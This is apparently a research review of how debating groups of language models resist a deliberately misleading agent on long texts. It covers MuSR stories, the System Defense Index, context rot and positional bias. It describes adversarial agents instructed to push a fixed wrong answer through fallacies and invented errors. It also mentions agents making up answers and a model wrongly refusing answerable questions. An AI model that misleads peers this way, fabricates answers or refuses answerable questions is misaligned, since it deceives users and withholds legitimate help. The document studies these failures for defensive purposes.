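# The reliability of groups of language models on long texts

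## How groups of language models answer questions about long texts

A language model is a program that produces text in reply to text. Several models can work on a question as a group. Each gives an answer, reads the others' answers, and revises its own over several rounds until the group settles on a single reply. Researchers call this procedure multi-agent debate. An agent here is one running instance of a language model with its own instructions and its own record of the conversation, so three agents can be three copies of the same model. Developers use these groups to catch errors that a single model would miss and to work through documents too long for one model to handle well. Whether the groups stay reliable as the text gets longer is an open question, partly because it is hard to define "longer".

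### Tokens, context and the context window

Models process text in tokens, which may be whole words, parts of words, single characters or punctuation marks. OpenAI estimates in *Understanding and counting tokens* that 100 tokens are about 75 English words, though the ratio varies with the model and the language. A model's context is all the text it receives as input when it answers. For an agent in a debate, the context consists of its instructions, the document, its earlier answers and the messages from other agents.

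A model's context window limits how much text it can process at once, including its own answer. Anthropic's Claude models have windows of either one million or 200,000 tokens, according to Claude Platform Docs' *Context windows*. A million tokens is roughly 750,000 words. Even when a text fits in the window, accuracy and recall fall as the number of tokens grows, according to the same documentation. This effect is informally called "context rot".

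### One debate, step by step

*Improving Factuality and Reasoning in Language Models through Multiagent Debate* (Du, Li and colleagues, 2023) describes a version of the debate procedure that later studies adopted. Each agent first answers alone. The software running the debate then copies the other agents' answers into each agent's context and asks for an updated response, repeating this for a fixed number of rounds. In *Talk Isn't Always Cheap* (2025), agent i in round t receives the question, its own previous answer and all the other agents' answers from round t − 1. The output is the set of answers the agents hold after the last round, T.

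One worked example from Du and colleagues shows an agent revising its answer. A chest holds 175 diamonds, 35 fewer rubies than diamonds, and twice as many emeralds as rubies. One agent correctly counts 595 gems. The other sets up the wrong equation, guesses at values and arrives at 225. After reading the correct solution, the second agent adopts the correct number of rubies but miscounts the emeralds and reports 560. It accepts 595 only after another exchange.

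With three agents debating for two rounds, a ChatGPT model of that period improved from 67.0% to 81.8% correct on arithmetic problems. A majority vote among separate answers reached only 69.0%, so most of the gain came from the debate. In some debates, every agent began with a wrong answer and the group still ended on the right one. These problems were at most a few sentences long, though, and the models are now several generations old. Du and colleagues also noticed that their agents were rather "agreeable". Prompts that made the agents more stubborn about their own solutions led to longer debates and better final answers.

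Zhang, Kan and colleagues (2025) used three speaking orders for agents in *When Allies Turn Foes*. In simultaneous talk, every agent works from the previous round's messages. In the one-by-one order, agents take turns and see what earlier speakers wrote in the same round, so the first speaker can influence the others before they have formed a view. In the hybrid order, agents answer independently in the first round and take turns after that.

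A debate produces a set of answers, so the group needs a rule for choosing one. In *Voting or Consensus?*, Kaesberg, Becker and colleagues (2025) compared seven rules using two Llama 3 models, with 8 and 70 billion parameters. Under a consensus rule, agents keep revising a shared solution until enough of them agree. A majority rule requires more than half of the agents, a supermajority rule more than 66%, and a unanimity rule all of them. Under a voting rule, agents choose among several solutions by voting after the third turn, and a tie leads to another round and a new vote. Simple voting gives each agent one vote. Other variants let agents rank the solutions, divide points among them or approve as many as they like.

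The choice of decision rule affects the results. With the smaller model, voting scored on average 13.2 percentage points higher than consensus on reasoning tasks, while consensus scored 2.8 points higher on knowledge tasks. Approval voting ended without a decision in 59% of cases because the agents tended to approve everything.

### A detective story with three readers

Suppose agents A, B and C read a 1,500-word story about a clockmaker who is killed in his workshop. The lodger claims he was on the evening train. Many paragraphs earlier, the stationmaster complains that snow has kept the line closed since noon. Together, these remarks show that the lodger is lying. The clockmaker also has a loud quarrel with his niece over a will, which has nothing to do with the killing.

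In the first round, A and B name the lodger, while C names the niece and cites the quarrel. In the second round, A cites the snow again and keeps its answer, but B switches to the niece. A majority vote would now choose the niece by two to one. Under a unanimity rule, the group would have no answer yet and would go to another round, with two models disagreeing with A instead of one.

B's switch is an example of influence, a change in one agent's answer caused by another agent's message, whether the new answer is better or worse. Conformity is adopting an answer because others hold it, as A would do if it later gave in only because the other two agreed. Conformity can also do some good. In *When Allies Turn Foes*, Zhang and colleagues describe a debate in which a misled agent reviewed the other agents' answers and rejoined the majority, which stopped the error from spreading further.

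### Shared and divided reading

All three agents in the example receive the whole story. This arrangement, called shared reading, lets any agent check another's claim against the source. In divided reading, each agent receives only part of the document. If A has the pages about the snow, B has the lodger's alibi and C has the quarrel, no agent can solve the case from its own pages, and C cannot check what A says about the snow against the text.

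In *Chain of Agents*, Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2024) divided a text into chunks and gave each chunk to one worker agent in a line. Each worker also received the question and a message from the worker before it, and a manager agent then answered from the last worker's message. Dividing the text let models with windows of about 8,000 tokens work on books that averaged over 108,000 words. It also kept each agent's context short, which helped because the models of the time had trouble finding the relevant passage in a long one. Finally, it reduced computation, because the computation needed to process one long input grows with the square of its length, while the computation for chunks of a fixed size grows only in proportion to the total length.

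The models in those experiments belonged to the PaLM 2, Gemini 1.0 and Claude 3 families. Million-token windows have since made the first reason much weaker, because most books now fit. The concern about focus remains, and Anthropic itself has warned about context rot. Shared reading also serves a separate purpose at any window size, which is to get several attempts at the same evidence.

### Honest mistakes and deliberate attacks

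C may have accused the niece because it overlooked the snow. In that case it is a collaborative agent, one that tries to answer correctly, and A's reply gives it a chance to reread the passage and change its answer. But C may instead have been instructed to argue for the niece whatever the story contains, which makes it an adversarial agent. Its first message could be the same in both cases. The difference shows in later rounds, when an adversarial C keeps accusing the niece regardless of the evidence.

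In *LONGAGENT* (Zhao, Zu and colleagues, 2024), a leader agent questioned members that each held one chunk of a long document. Members usually answered correctly when their chunk contained the answer, but when it didn't, they frequently made one up, even after training on examples that required them to decline. The members ran on LLaMA 2 with 7 billion parameters, a small model by current standards, but the set-up shows how a group can produce many confident wrong answers even when no member is designed to mislead.

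Laboratory attacks are more controlled. In *When Allies Turn Foes*, Zhang and colleagues told each adversarial agent to convince the others of a specific wrong option, the one listed just after the correct answer, and to counter their arguments. Such experiments are easy to repeat and score, but they measure only how well a group resists a member that never concedes. They do not measure how often unintended errors arise, or how well a group performs when several copies of the same model all overlook the same sentence.

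### Holding firm and being right

Stability is how well a group keeps its answer when something disturbs it, such as a misleading message. Group reliability is how often the final answer is correct over many questions and repeated runs. A group can have one without the other. If A, B and C had all missed the snow and agreed on the niece, a fourth agent arguing for the family doctor might not change their answer. The group would then be stable but wrong, since the niece is innocent.

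A group can score well on resistance to attack while holding a wrong answer. The System Defense Index, the measure of resistance in *When Allies Turn Foes*, counts only switches to the adversarial agent's answer, so a group that starts with a different wrong answer and never changes it gets full marks. Techniques that make agents firmer also risk making them keep wrong answers. Zhang and colleagues found that asking agents to double-check their own answers generally helped against attacks, but they warn that an agent confident in a wrong answer may become unable to correct it through further reasoning.

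Li, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Behavior of Single LLM-Driven Multi-Agent Systems*, found a related pattern in groups of up to eight agents running on Llama 3.1 and Qwen2.5. They used "stability" in a slightly different sense, to mean the consistency of a group's output. Consistency generally declined as they added agents, but past a certain size it sometimes improved again because the groups were failing consistently, which they called "pseudo-stability". The questions were short exam items, so the finding is about group size, not long documents.

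### What "long" can mean

In *When Allies Turn Foes*, groups yielded to adversarial agents more readily on MuSR than on short knowledge questions. MuSR is a set of long stories with multiple-choice questions that take several steps of reasoning. Zhang and colleagues left open how to keep groups stable on long texts. But the two kinds of question differ in much besides length. A test of length alone would keep the agents, the question and the misleading member fixed, change only the amount of text, and measure whether the group yields more often and ends up wrong more often.

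Text can grow in three places. The document may be long. The transcript, the part of the context made up of the agents' messages, may be long because there are many agents or rounds. Each message may also be long, as when a prompt asks every agent for a detailed, step-by-step explanation.

The clockmaker's story shows why these should be kept apart. It is about 2,000 tokens long. With messages of 300 words, or 400 tokens, three agents produce 2,400 tokens in two rounds, so the transcript is already longer than the story. The same transcript would be less than 2% as long as a novel of 100,000 words. With the short story, the risk is that the discussion crowds out the evidence, whereas with the novel, the evidence may be hard to find even before the discussion starts. Longer messages could help or hurt, since they leave room for quotations that others can check but also for a more elaborate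 case against the niece.

Experiments differ in how much of the conversation they show each agent. Li and colleagues showed every agent the entire conversation so far, and the total number of tokens grew with the square of the number of agents. Kaesberg and colleagues showed agents messages from at most two turns, to limit the context. Experiments also differ in where they place the document. In the formal procedure of *Talk Isn't Always Cheap*, each agent receives the question again in every round. In *When Allies Turn Foes*, the question, including the story, appears only in the opening prompt. The later-round prompt contains the other agents' answers and a request for an update, so an agent has read its peers' answers more recently than the story.

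None of this is about running out of room. Zhang and colleagues give the average length of the MuSR texts as "5k" without naming a unit. Even if they mean words, that is under 7,000 tokens, or about 3% of a 200,000-token window. There are four candidate explanations for why groups might nevertheless do worse:

- The evidence is harder to find in a longer text, so agents start out with shakier answers and have less to set against a confident peer.
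- The model has no prior knowledge to fall back on, because an invented story contains facts that no training text could have supplied.
- A peer's short, recent claim is easier to use than the distant passage that would refute it.
- The questions are harder, and a group would waver just as much over short questions of equal difficulty.

There is some evidence that the benchmarks differ in difficulty. In the tests by Kaesberg and colleagues, a single Llama 3 model with 8 billion parameters, not prompted to reason step by step, scored 44.8% on MMLU, a benchmark of short exam questions, and 25.8% on MuSR. Raw scores are an imperfect guide, since benchmarks can differ in how many options they offer and so in how often a guess is correct. Missing prior knowledge can also be separated from length, at least in principle. If missing knowledge is what weakens the group, three agents should be just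 as easy to mislead about a clockmaker whose whole story fits in one paragraph.

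## Benchmark evidence on MuSR of how groups resist a misleading agent

MuSR, short for "multistep soft reasoning", is a set of 756 multiple-choice questions about invented stories. Sprague, Ye and colleagues (*MuSR*, 2023) built it because earlier tests tended to combine natural prose with easy reasoning, or hard reasoning with artificial prose. Zhang and colleagues later used it for the long-text part of their attack experiments, so their finding about long texts depends heavily on what these stories are like.

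### Three kinds of story

Each murder mystery has two suspects, and the murderer is the one with a means, a motive and an opportunity. The innocent suspect has two of the three, plus a suspicious trait unrelated to the crime. In one published example, someone kills Mack with a nunchaku at a bungee-jumping site. Mackenzie trains with nunchaku, bought one a week earlier, envied Mack and was at the site. Ana had a motive, because Mack mocked her faith, and an opportunity, because she shared a car with him that morning, but nothing connects her to the weapon. Her suspicious trait is that she nervously cleans the car while a detective questions her.

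In the object placement stories, people move things while some of the others are looking elsewhere. The reader must say where a given person would search for an object, which is the last place that person saw it go, even if someone has moved it since. In the team allocation stories, the reader assigns three people to two tasks, using hints in the text about how good each person is at each task and how well each pair gets along. The best assignment scores clearly higher than the others on a hidden scoring scheme.

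Sprague and colleagues generated the stories backwards from their answers. A program chose the facts that decide the answer, such as which suspect had an opportunity. GPT-4 then broke each fact into smaller facts that together imply it. Some of these smaller facts go into the story, while others are common knowledge the reader must supply. Automatic checks rejected steps that revealed too much, such as by using the word "motive". GPT-4 wrote the longer stories chapter by chapter, because it dropped facts when it had to include them all at once. A typical question takes about ten steps of reasoning.

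| Story type | Questions | Score from guessing | Average length | Human majority | GPT-4 at launch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Murder mysteries | 250 | 50.0% | 900 | 94.1% | 80.4% |
| Object placements | 256 | 24.6% | 777 | 95.0% | 60.9% |
| Team allocation | 250 | 33.3% | 503 | 100.0% | 68.4% |

The lengths are averages over 25 examples of each type. They have no stated unit, but they fit the description of the murder mysteries as roughly 1,000 words long. The guessing scores correspond to two options for a murder mystery, about four for an object placement and three for a team allocation.

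The human column gives the majority answer of three annotators on 34 to 40 questions of each type. Four of the seven annotators had helped create the benchmark, but the most accurate was a student who had not worked on it. GPT-4's prompt explained how to solve each type of story, and adding a solved example raised its scores to 86.0%, 72.3% and 88.4%. Llama 2 with 70 billion parameters got 48.8% on the murder mysteries, no better than the 50% expected from random guessing.

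These scores date from 2023 and are now mainly of historical interest. Zhang and colleagues report later results for GPT-4.1-mini, a 2025 model, but only in groups with one adversarial agent. Average accuracy on MuSR ranged from roughly 50% to 80%, depending on group size. Because the attack also affected accuracy, these results do not show how well GPT-4.1-mini solves the stories alone.

### How the attack experiment worked

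Zhang and colleagues put between one and five collaborative agents in a group with one or two adversarial agents, which gives ten possible groups. Each group talked for three rounds. The questions came from three sources, which were meant to represent different kinds of collaboration:

- **BlendQA** is a mixture of 100 short questions that a model has to answer from what it learned in training. They come from MMLU, from a set of Indian medical entrance exams called MedMCQA, and from a set of everyday reasoning questions called CommonsenseQA.
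- **MuSR** supplied 50 questions, which a model has to answer from the story in front of it.
- **CEB** supplied 100 questions about social bias, such as whether a sentence expresses a stereotype.

Each adversarial agent argued for a wrong answer fixed in advance. Zhang and colleagues checked a sample of these arguments by hand to confirm that they opposed the correct answer. The agents typically confused two concepts, introduced a calculation mistake or relied on a logical fallacy.

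Collaborative agents were prompted to treat the other agents' reasoning as "additional advice", with no warning that anyone might be trying to mislead them. This probably made every group easier to sway on any benchmark, so the absolute scores may not carry over to groups with more cautious instructions.

The adversarial agents followed their instructions at about the same rate on BlendQA (96.2%), MuSR (97.9%) and CEB (95.1%). A difference in results between the benchmarks therefore can't be due to adversaries refusing their instructions more often on one of them. It could still be due to the quality of the adversaries' arguments.

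The study used four models but ran only GPT-4.1-mini and Llama 3.3 70B on the MuSR stories. It also tested self-reflection, larger groups and prior consensus as defences against the misleading agent, and all three generally helped.

### How the System Defense Index works

The System Defense Index, or SDI, combines how late the collaborative agents adopt the adversarial answer with how rarely they give it. For a single question, the formula is:

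SDI = F / (T + 1) × C

T is the number of rounds. F is the average round in which an agent first adopts the adversarial answer, and an agent that never adopts it counts as T + 1. C is the share of the agents' answers, over all rounds, that differ from the adversarial answer. F and C exclude any agent that gives the adversarial answer in round 1. A benchmark's score is the average over its questions.

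Suppose three collaborative agents talk with an adversary for three rounds. One never adopts the adversary's answer, one adopts it in round 2 and keeps it, and one adopts it in round 3. Their first-adoption rounds are 4 (for the agent that never adopts it), 2 and 3, which average 3. The agents give three, one and two answers that differ from the adversary's, or six out of nine. The SDI is therefore 3/4 × 6/9 = 0.5.

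The highest possible score is 1, but the lowest is above 0 because every agent counted gave a different answer in round 1 and can't adopt the adversarial one before round 2. With three rounds, the lowest score is 2/4 × 1/3 = 1/6, or about 0.17, which occurs when the whole group adopts the adversarial answer in round 2 and keeps it. A score of 0.5 is therefore closer to the minimum than it would be on a scale starting at 0.

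The index also isn't the share of agents that resisted. A lone collaborative agent scores 1 if it holds out, 0.5 if it gives way in round 3, and 0.17 if it gives way in round 2 and doesn't switch back. An average of 0.67 could mean that the agent held out on 60% of the questions and gave way in round 2 on the rest, or that it held out on only 34% and gave way in round 3 on the rest. The underlying answers are needed to work out how often the adversary succeeded.

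The score also depends on whether the agents that give way are in the same group as the ones that don't. If two agents work on one question, and one holds out while the other gives way in round 2, the score is 0.5. If the same two agents work alone on separate questions and behave in the same way, their average score is 0.58, even though the number of switches is the same. This matters because Zhang and colleagues average over groups of very different sizes.

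### Scores on the three benchmarks

The scores below are averages over groups with one to five collaborative agents. All groups used the hybrid speaking order, in which agents answer independently in the first round and take turns after that.

| Benchmark | GPT-4.1-mini, one adversary | GPT-4.1-mini, two adversaries | Llama 3.3 70B, one adversary | Llama 3.3 70B, two adversaries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
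| BlendQA | 0.81 | 0.68 | 0.80 | 0.69 |
| MuSR | 0.67 | 0.53 | 0.65 | 0.55 |
| CEB | 0.70 | 0.52 | 0.72 | 0.60 |

Scores on MuSR stories were 0.14 or 0.15 lower than on BlendQA's short knowledge questions in every column. Adding a second adversarial agent lowered scores by about as much, between 0.10 and 0.18.

Zhang and colleagues concluded that groups are easier to influence when the answer depends on an external text than when it rests on the model's own knowledge.

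The paper gives no error margins, and 50 stories is a small sample. But the score for each question must lie between 0.17 and 1, which limits the sampling error. The 95% margin on the difference between MuSR and BlendQA is at most about 0.13 or 0.14 in either direction. The observed gaps are at or just above that limit, and the true margin is probably smaller, so chance in the selection of questions is unlikely to explain the gaps. The differences between MuSR and CEB are 0.07 or less, which is too small to establish which of the two is worse.

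The averages don't show how much results differed between groups. On MuSR with one adversary, GPT-4.1-mini scored around 0.4 when the group had only one collaborative agent and around 0.8 in the larger groups. Agents also changed their answers less in larger groups. Over the three rounds, an agent gave nearly 1.8 different answers on average in the smallest groups and about 1.2 in the largest. This count includes changes for the better, so a higher count doesn't necessarily mean more errors.

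Small groups were also vulnerable on short questions. On BlendQA, accuracy fell by 52 percentage points between the first round and the last when one adversary faced a lone GPT-4.1-mini agent, and by 8 points when there were five collaborative agents. Zhang and colleagues give no matching table of accuracy losses for MuSR, so the comparison between long and short texts rests mainly on the SDI, which measures stability rather than correctness.

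### The order of speaking

Groups resisted the misleading agent best when all agents spoke at once and worst when they took turns from the start. The hybrid order usually fell in between. This ranking did not hold for every group size, which Zhang and colleagues attribute to randomness in the models' replies, but the overall pattern appeared on all three benchmarks.

On MuSR, with GPT-4.1-mini and one adversary, scores ranged from about 0.5 to 0.7 when agents took turns throughout, and from about 0.5 to 0.9 when they spoke simultaneously. The highest scores differ by about 0.2, more than the gap between MuSR and BlendQA.

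Zhang and colleagues attribute the difference to delay. In the clockmaker's murder, if agents A, B and C take turns and C persuades B early in round 2, A can read B's new answer in the same round. A then faces two agents accusing the niece instead of one. If they speak simultaneously, A won't see that B has switched until round 3, when the discussion is almost over.

That explanation leaves open whether simultaneous talk reduces the spread of a wrong answer or only slows it. The SDI rises when agents take longer to give way, and these groups stopped after three rounds. A group that needs one extra round to be misled would score better, even if it ended up just as wrong after ten rounds.

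The index may also understate the harm from taking turns. An agent that speaks after the adversary in round 1 may adopt the wrong answer immediately. The formula excludes agents that gave the adversarial answer in that round, so it doesn't count the attack's quickest successes. The benchmark scores in the table are unaffected because those groups answered independently in round 1.

### Does the gap come from length?

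CEB is the best reason for doubt, because its scores are about as low as MuSR's even though its items are short. Song Wang and colleagues, who introduced the benchmark in *CEB* (2024), built many of the items from a sentence or two of context. In a typical item, two organisers of a book club are 24 and 78 years old, and the model must choose whether it would be a more serious stereotype to say that the younger one was forgetful or that the older one was. The longest items describe people's finances and are only about 200 words long.

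A group can therefore be just as easy to mislead about two sentences as about a story of several hundred words. Length may still hurt groups on MuSR, because low scores on two benchmarks can have different causes. CEB questions often call for a judgement about what counts as a stereotype, and an agent may reasonably change its answer to such a question. But if length were the main cause of instability in groups, the CEB results should be closer to the BlendQA results than they are.

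Zhang and colleagues favour an explanation based on prior knowledge. A model's training may let it recognise an adversary's false claim about the liver, but its only information about Mack and Mackenzie comes from the story. This explanation fits the gap between BlendQA and MuSR well, and it would apply equally to a very short invented story. It doesn't explain the CEB results, because there the model has little text to go back to and has to rely on its general understanding of society.

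On hard questions, an agent is less sure of its answer and has less reason to stick to it. MuSR was hard for the models of 2023, and parts of CEB were harder still. When GPT-4 had to decide whether a sentence expressed a stereotype, it scored between 51.0% and 69.5%, depending on the social group, while random guessing would score 50%. It scored about 90% or more on toxic language. Zhang and colleagues do not say which CEB tasks their 100 questions came from, so their sample may have been easy or hard.

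There is little evidence that MuSR is harder for the models in the attack experiment. The smaller Llama 3 model scored 25.8% in the tests by Kaesberg and colleagues, but guessing on the full benchmark would score about 36%. A result below that suggests a problem other than difficulty, such as answers in the wrong format, or a different selection of stories. Researchers could check by measuring how often GPT-4.1-mini and Llama 3.3 answer the stories and the short questions correctly on their own, and then matching stories with short questions of equal difficulty.

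Instructions may also matter. GPT-4's score on the murder mysteries rose from 65.6% to 80.4% when Sprague and colleagues explained that the culprit must have a means, a motive and an opportunity. Zhang and colleagues' general prompt for their agents does not include this rule. Unless they added it to each question, the agents had no agreed standard for choosing between two suspects, and an adversary could argue that Ana had the stronger motive.

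The number of answer options affects the SDI even when the adversary has no influence. A MuSR murder mystery has only two suspects, so every wrong answer is the adversary's answer. MMLU and MedMCQA questions have four options and CommonsenseQA questions have five, so an agent can answer incorrectly without lowering the SDI.

An invented example shows the size of the effect. Suppose a lone agent starts with the right answer and, in each later round, has a 10% chance of drifting to a random wrong option, where it then stays. Although nobody has persuaded the agent of anything, its expected SDI is 0.87 with two options and 0.96 with four.

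MuSR mixes three story types, which reduces the effect. If the 50 questions were spread evenly over the three types, the same drift would produce an average of 0.92, about 0.04 below a set of four-option questions, which is roughly a quarter of the observed gap. Zhang and colleagues do not report how many of the questions were murder mysteries, and the effect would be larger if many were. Most of the CEB questions with fixed options have only two, so the same problem may have lowered CEB's score by more.

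A run without an adversary would settle this, because the researchers could count how often agents drift to the same wrong option when nobody argues for it and subtract that from the result. Zhang and colleagues did run some groups without an adversary on BlendQA, but they used them to track how quickly the agents agreed. The SDI has no such baseline on any of the three benchmarks.

The design of the MuSR stories makes the adversary's job easier. An adversary accusing Ana can point to her motive, the shared car and her nervous cleaning, all of which are in the text. On a chemistry exam question, the adversary may have to invent a fact or hide a mistake in a calculation. A true but incomplete argument is probably harder to reject than a false one. A murder mystery only a paragraph long would give the adversary the same advantage if the innocent suspect had two of the three marks of guilt.

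Difficulty and the number of options could each help explain the low scores on both MuSR and CEB. Length can explain only one of them, so it is a less convincing main cause, although it could add to the effect of the others.

### How long the stories are

Zhang and colleagues give the average length of a MuSR text as "5k", which is most likely a count of characters, since 5,000 characters of English make between 800 and 900 words. The three story types average about 730 words, or about 1,000 tokens, and even the murder mysteries are only around 1,000 words, so the figure can't be a count of words or tokens.

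The "long" texts in this experiment are about two pages, half the length of the clockmaker's story, and a group can write more than that in a single round. The agents may have struggled more with the length of the discussion than with that of the document, but the same would apply to BlendQA, where the discussion is just as long and the question is much shorter.

The comparison therefore covers only a small part of the range of text lengths that matters in practice, and it can't show what would happen with a 50-page contract or a novel. It also doesn't show how the score changes as a text grows, because Zhang and colleagues did not compare shorter and longer stories within MuSR. The benchmark would allow this to some extent, since team allocation stories are a little over half as long as murder mysteries, but the two types also differ in the reasoning they require and in the number of answer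 options.

MuSR's development tests provide a slightly better comparison, though for one model working alone. Sprague and colleagues generated two early versions of the object placement stories, with average lengths of 380 and 793, which kept 83% and 82% of the intended facts. GPT-4 scored 78% on the shorter version and 65% on the longer one. This drop is consistent with an effect of length, but there were only 25 examples of each version, and some of these early stories may have been ambiguous. On the murder mysteries, GPT-4 scored 60% on both versions, although the longer one was more than twice the length and kept far more of the facts.

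### Whether the result holds for newer models

No published study seems to have repeated the three-benchmark comparison on newer models. GPT-4.1-mini and Llama 3.3 both came out before mid-2025, and the gap could have widened or narrowed since then.

The study's BlendQA results suggest that resistance may depend heavily on the choice of model. QwQ-32B, which is trained to reason at length before it answers, was the most resistant of the four models on that benchmark, despite having less than half as many parameters as the Llama model. When a lone QwQ agent faced one adversary, accuracy fell by 14 percentage points over the three rounds, compared with 52 for GPT-4.1-mini and 58 for Llama 3.3. Zhang and colleagues did not run QwQ on MuSR, so the study does not show whether its greater resistance on short questions would extend to the stories.

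## What longer text does to a single model

The MuSR comparison changed the questions along with the amount of text. Tests of a single model can avoid this by keeping each question fixed and adding irrelevant text. *Same Task, More Tokens* (Levy, Jacoby and Goldberg, 2024) did this with reasoning questions, varying the filler's length, type and position. In every version of the test, the models of the time reasoned worse at lengths far below their technical maximum, though the size of the drop varied.

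A drop like that can have several causes. The model may miss the sentence it needs, or find it but reason from it less well. It may also give some text extra weight because of its position. The cause matters in a group because if one model misses a sentence, another can quote it, whereas a preference for recent text would give more influence to the model that responded last.

### Finding the evidence

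In the standard test, a model answers a question about one sentence hidden in a long, irrelevant text. Recent models score almost perfectly when the question and the sentence share the same words. *NoLiMa* (Modarressi, Deilamsalehy and colleagues, 2025) is a harder version that removes this overlap. For example, one question is which character has been to Helsinki, but the text says only that Yuki lives next to the Kiasma museum, so the model has to know where the museum is. At 32,000 tokens, 11 of the 13 models tested scored less than half their short-text scores. GPT-4o, one of the exceptions, still fell from 99.3% to 69.7%.

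The clockmaker's story poses the same problem. To answer who killed him, a model has to pick out a complaint about snow on a railway line. The complaint shares no words with the question and matters only because of the lodger's alibi.

Small models still do worse on longer texts. In *Query-Guided RoPE Modulation for Lost-in-the-Middle Mitigation in Long-Context LLMs* (2026), Qwen2.5-7B's score on NoLiMa fell from 36.7% at 4,000 tokens to 17.2% at 32,000, and Qwen3-4B's fell from 30.6% to 4.0%. On a more conventional question-answering task, both models scored around 86% at 4,000 tokens and lost only about 15 percentage points by 64,000. The loss therefore depends on the task as well as the length.

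*Context Rot* (Hong, Troynikov and Huber, July 2025) tested 18 models, including GPT-4.1, Claude 4 and Gemini 2.5. Each model had to answer a question using a sentence hidden in a longer text. The question and the sentence stayed the same while the surrounding text varied over eight lengths. Performance fell as the text grew, and it fell faster when the question and the sentence were less alike in meaning.

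They also added distractors, which are sentences on the right topic that don't answer the question. For example, when the question was about the best writing advice from a college classmate, one distractor gave the best advice from a college professor. A single distractor lowered scores, and four lowered them further. Some distractors did more harm than others, and these differences grew with length. Similarly, *UNREAL* (2026) found on NoLiMa that passages a search had picked out as relevant did more harm than the same number of random passages. The gap widened as more text was added, even though the correct passage was always there.

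A misleading message from another agent resembles a distractor because it is on topic and offers a wrong answer. If the comparison holds, the same message should mislead a model more after a long document than after a short one. But the distractors in these tests were anonymous sentences inside the text, while an agent's message is labeled and comes at the end, so we can't infer from these results how large the effect would be in a debate.

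Hong and colleagues also tested models on 306 questions about past chats. Each model saw either the whole history, about 113,000 tokens on average, or only the relevant parts, about 300 tokens. All the models did much better with the short version. Letting them reason before answering raised scores on both versions but didn't close the gap. The Claude models had the widest gap, largely because they declined to answer when unsure. For example, Claude Sonnet 4 replied that the history gave no dates for a gardening workshop and a tomato planting, when it gave both. Chroma, which ran the tests, sells software for finding relevant passages, so it has a commercial interest in results like these.

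### Reasoning from evidence that the model can find

In *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval*, Du, Tian and colleagues (2025) tried to remove the difficulty of finding the evidence. (This is not the Du of the debate study.) They put all the evidence in one block at the start, followed by filler and then the question. In a separate run, they asked the model to recite the evidence word for word. Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters did this for 970 of 1,000 MMLU problems stretched to 30,000 tokens, yet its accuracy on those problems fell by 24.2%. Reciting the evidence on request doesn't prove that the model used it when answering, but it makes failure to find the evidence a less likely explanation for the drop.

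The filler in that test was essays, which might have distracted the model. When the researchers replaced the essays with blank spaces, Llama and Mistral 7B both still lost at least 7 points at 30,000 tokens. The researchers then masked the filler so that the models could not process it, which left the distance between the evidence and the question as the only difference from the short version. The table gives accuracy without filler and the change, in percentage points, with two amounts of masked filler.

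| Task | Llama, no filler | 3,750 tokens | 30,000 tokens | Mistral, no filler | 3,750 tokens | 30,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adding three numbers from a list | 97.0% | −11.0 | −50.0 | 66.0% | −5.0 | −34.0 |
| School maths (GSM8K) | 86.1% | −1.7 | −19.6 | 64.5% | −2.1 | −15.1 |
| Exam questions (MMLU) | 62.8% | −11.3 | −21.1 | 53.8% | −4.7 | −11.8 |
| Programming (HumanEval) | 57.3% | −5.5 | −50.0 | 34.8% | −7.3 | −7.9 |

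Scores still dropped by up to 20 points for Llama and 17 for Mistral when the blank spaces came first and the evidence was right beside the question, so distance doesn't fully explain the decline either. On maths problems with about 26,000 tokens of essays, Mistral's accuracy rose from 35.5% to 66.7% when it first recited the evidence and then solved the problem from a new, short prompt without the essays.

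Larger models were less affected. With 30,000 blank spaces, GPT-4o lost 7 points on the maths problems and 1 point on MMLU, while Gemini 2.0 gained 6 points on the maths problems and lost 4 on MMLU. The same table shows a drop of nearly 68 points for Claude on MMLU, but this result is hard to interpret. The paper names two different versions of Claude, and it prints identical results for two of the four tasks, which suggests a copying error.

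The columns for 3,750 tokens are the closest in length to the MuSR attack experiment, where the stories run to about 1,000 tokens and a debate can add a few thousand more. At 3,750 tokens, the two small models lost between about 2 and 11 points. The attack experiment used GPT-4.1-mini and Llama 3.3 70B, which are stronger, so they would probably lose less. Longer text could contribute to the lower scores on MuSR, but its effect seems too small to be the main cause.

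Researchers disagree about whether search or reasoning is the bigger weakness. *The Bottleneck Is Retrieval, Not Reading* (2026) adapted NoLiMa to texts of 10,000 to one million characters and required models to answer and cite the supporting sentence. Its title identifies search as the bigger weakness. The two positions are partly compatible, because NoLiMa makes the evidence hard to recognise, while Du, Tian and colleagues made it as easy to find as they could.

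### Favouring text by its position

*Lost in the Middle* (2023), the source of the best-known result on position, placed the document containing the answer at different points among documents without it. According to the summary in *Lost in the Middle, and In-Between* (2024), accuracy was lowest when the answer was in the middle and higher when it was near the beginning or end. None of the models worked equally well at every position.

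Later results are less consistent. *HELMET* (2024), which placed facts at six depths in texts of up to 128,000 tokens, found that models generally favoured text nearest the end. In *Found in the Middle* (2024), the small model Vicuna-7B strongly favoured the first document when the answer was in the middle. Hong and colleagues found no notable difference between 11 positions on their hidden-sentence test. But when models had to copy a long run of one repeated word with a single different word in it, they placed the different word most accurately if it came early.

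If a model favours recent text, another agent's message has an advantage over the document's text that grows with the document's length. Suppose the remark about the snow comes halfway through the clockmaker's story, which is about 2,000 tokens long. After two rounds of debate, the remark is about 3,400 tokens back, behind the other 1,000 tokens of the story and six messages of 400 tokens each. In a novel of 100,000 words, a remark at the halfway point would be about 69,000 tokens back after the same debate. In both cases, C's latest accusation would be within the last few hundred or thousand tokens.

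C's message also answers the question directly by naming a killer, whereas the snow has to be combined with the alibi before it answers the question. The NoLiMa results suggest that models lose this kind of evidence first. So a short message at the end could outweigh the story even in a model that doesn't favour recent text. In a model like Vicuna, which favours the beginning, the story might still outweigh the message, at least if the important passage came early.

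There is some direct evidence that a model's conclusion can override the text it should be based on. *When Reasoning Traces Conflict with Evidence* (2026) tested this by inserting a wrong conclusion into a model's reasoning before it gave its final answer. Four sizes of Qwen3 gave the inserted answer in 27.5% to 41.8% of the edited cases, even though the full evidence was still in the context. Evidence helped most when it came before the conclusion. For Qwen3-4B on one set of questions, deleting the reasoning changed 44.8% of answers, while deleting all the evidence changed 24.0%.

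A model may trust its own notes more than a message from another agent, so these figures don't apply directly to debates. But they suggest a risk in the common set-up where agents see the story once and then read repeated rounds of conclusions about it.

### How much of this remains in newer models

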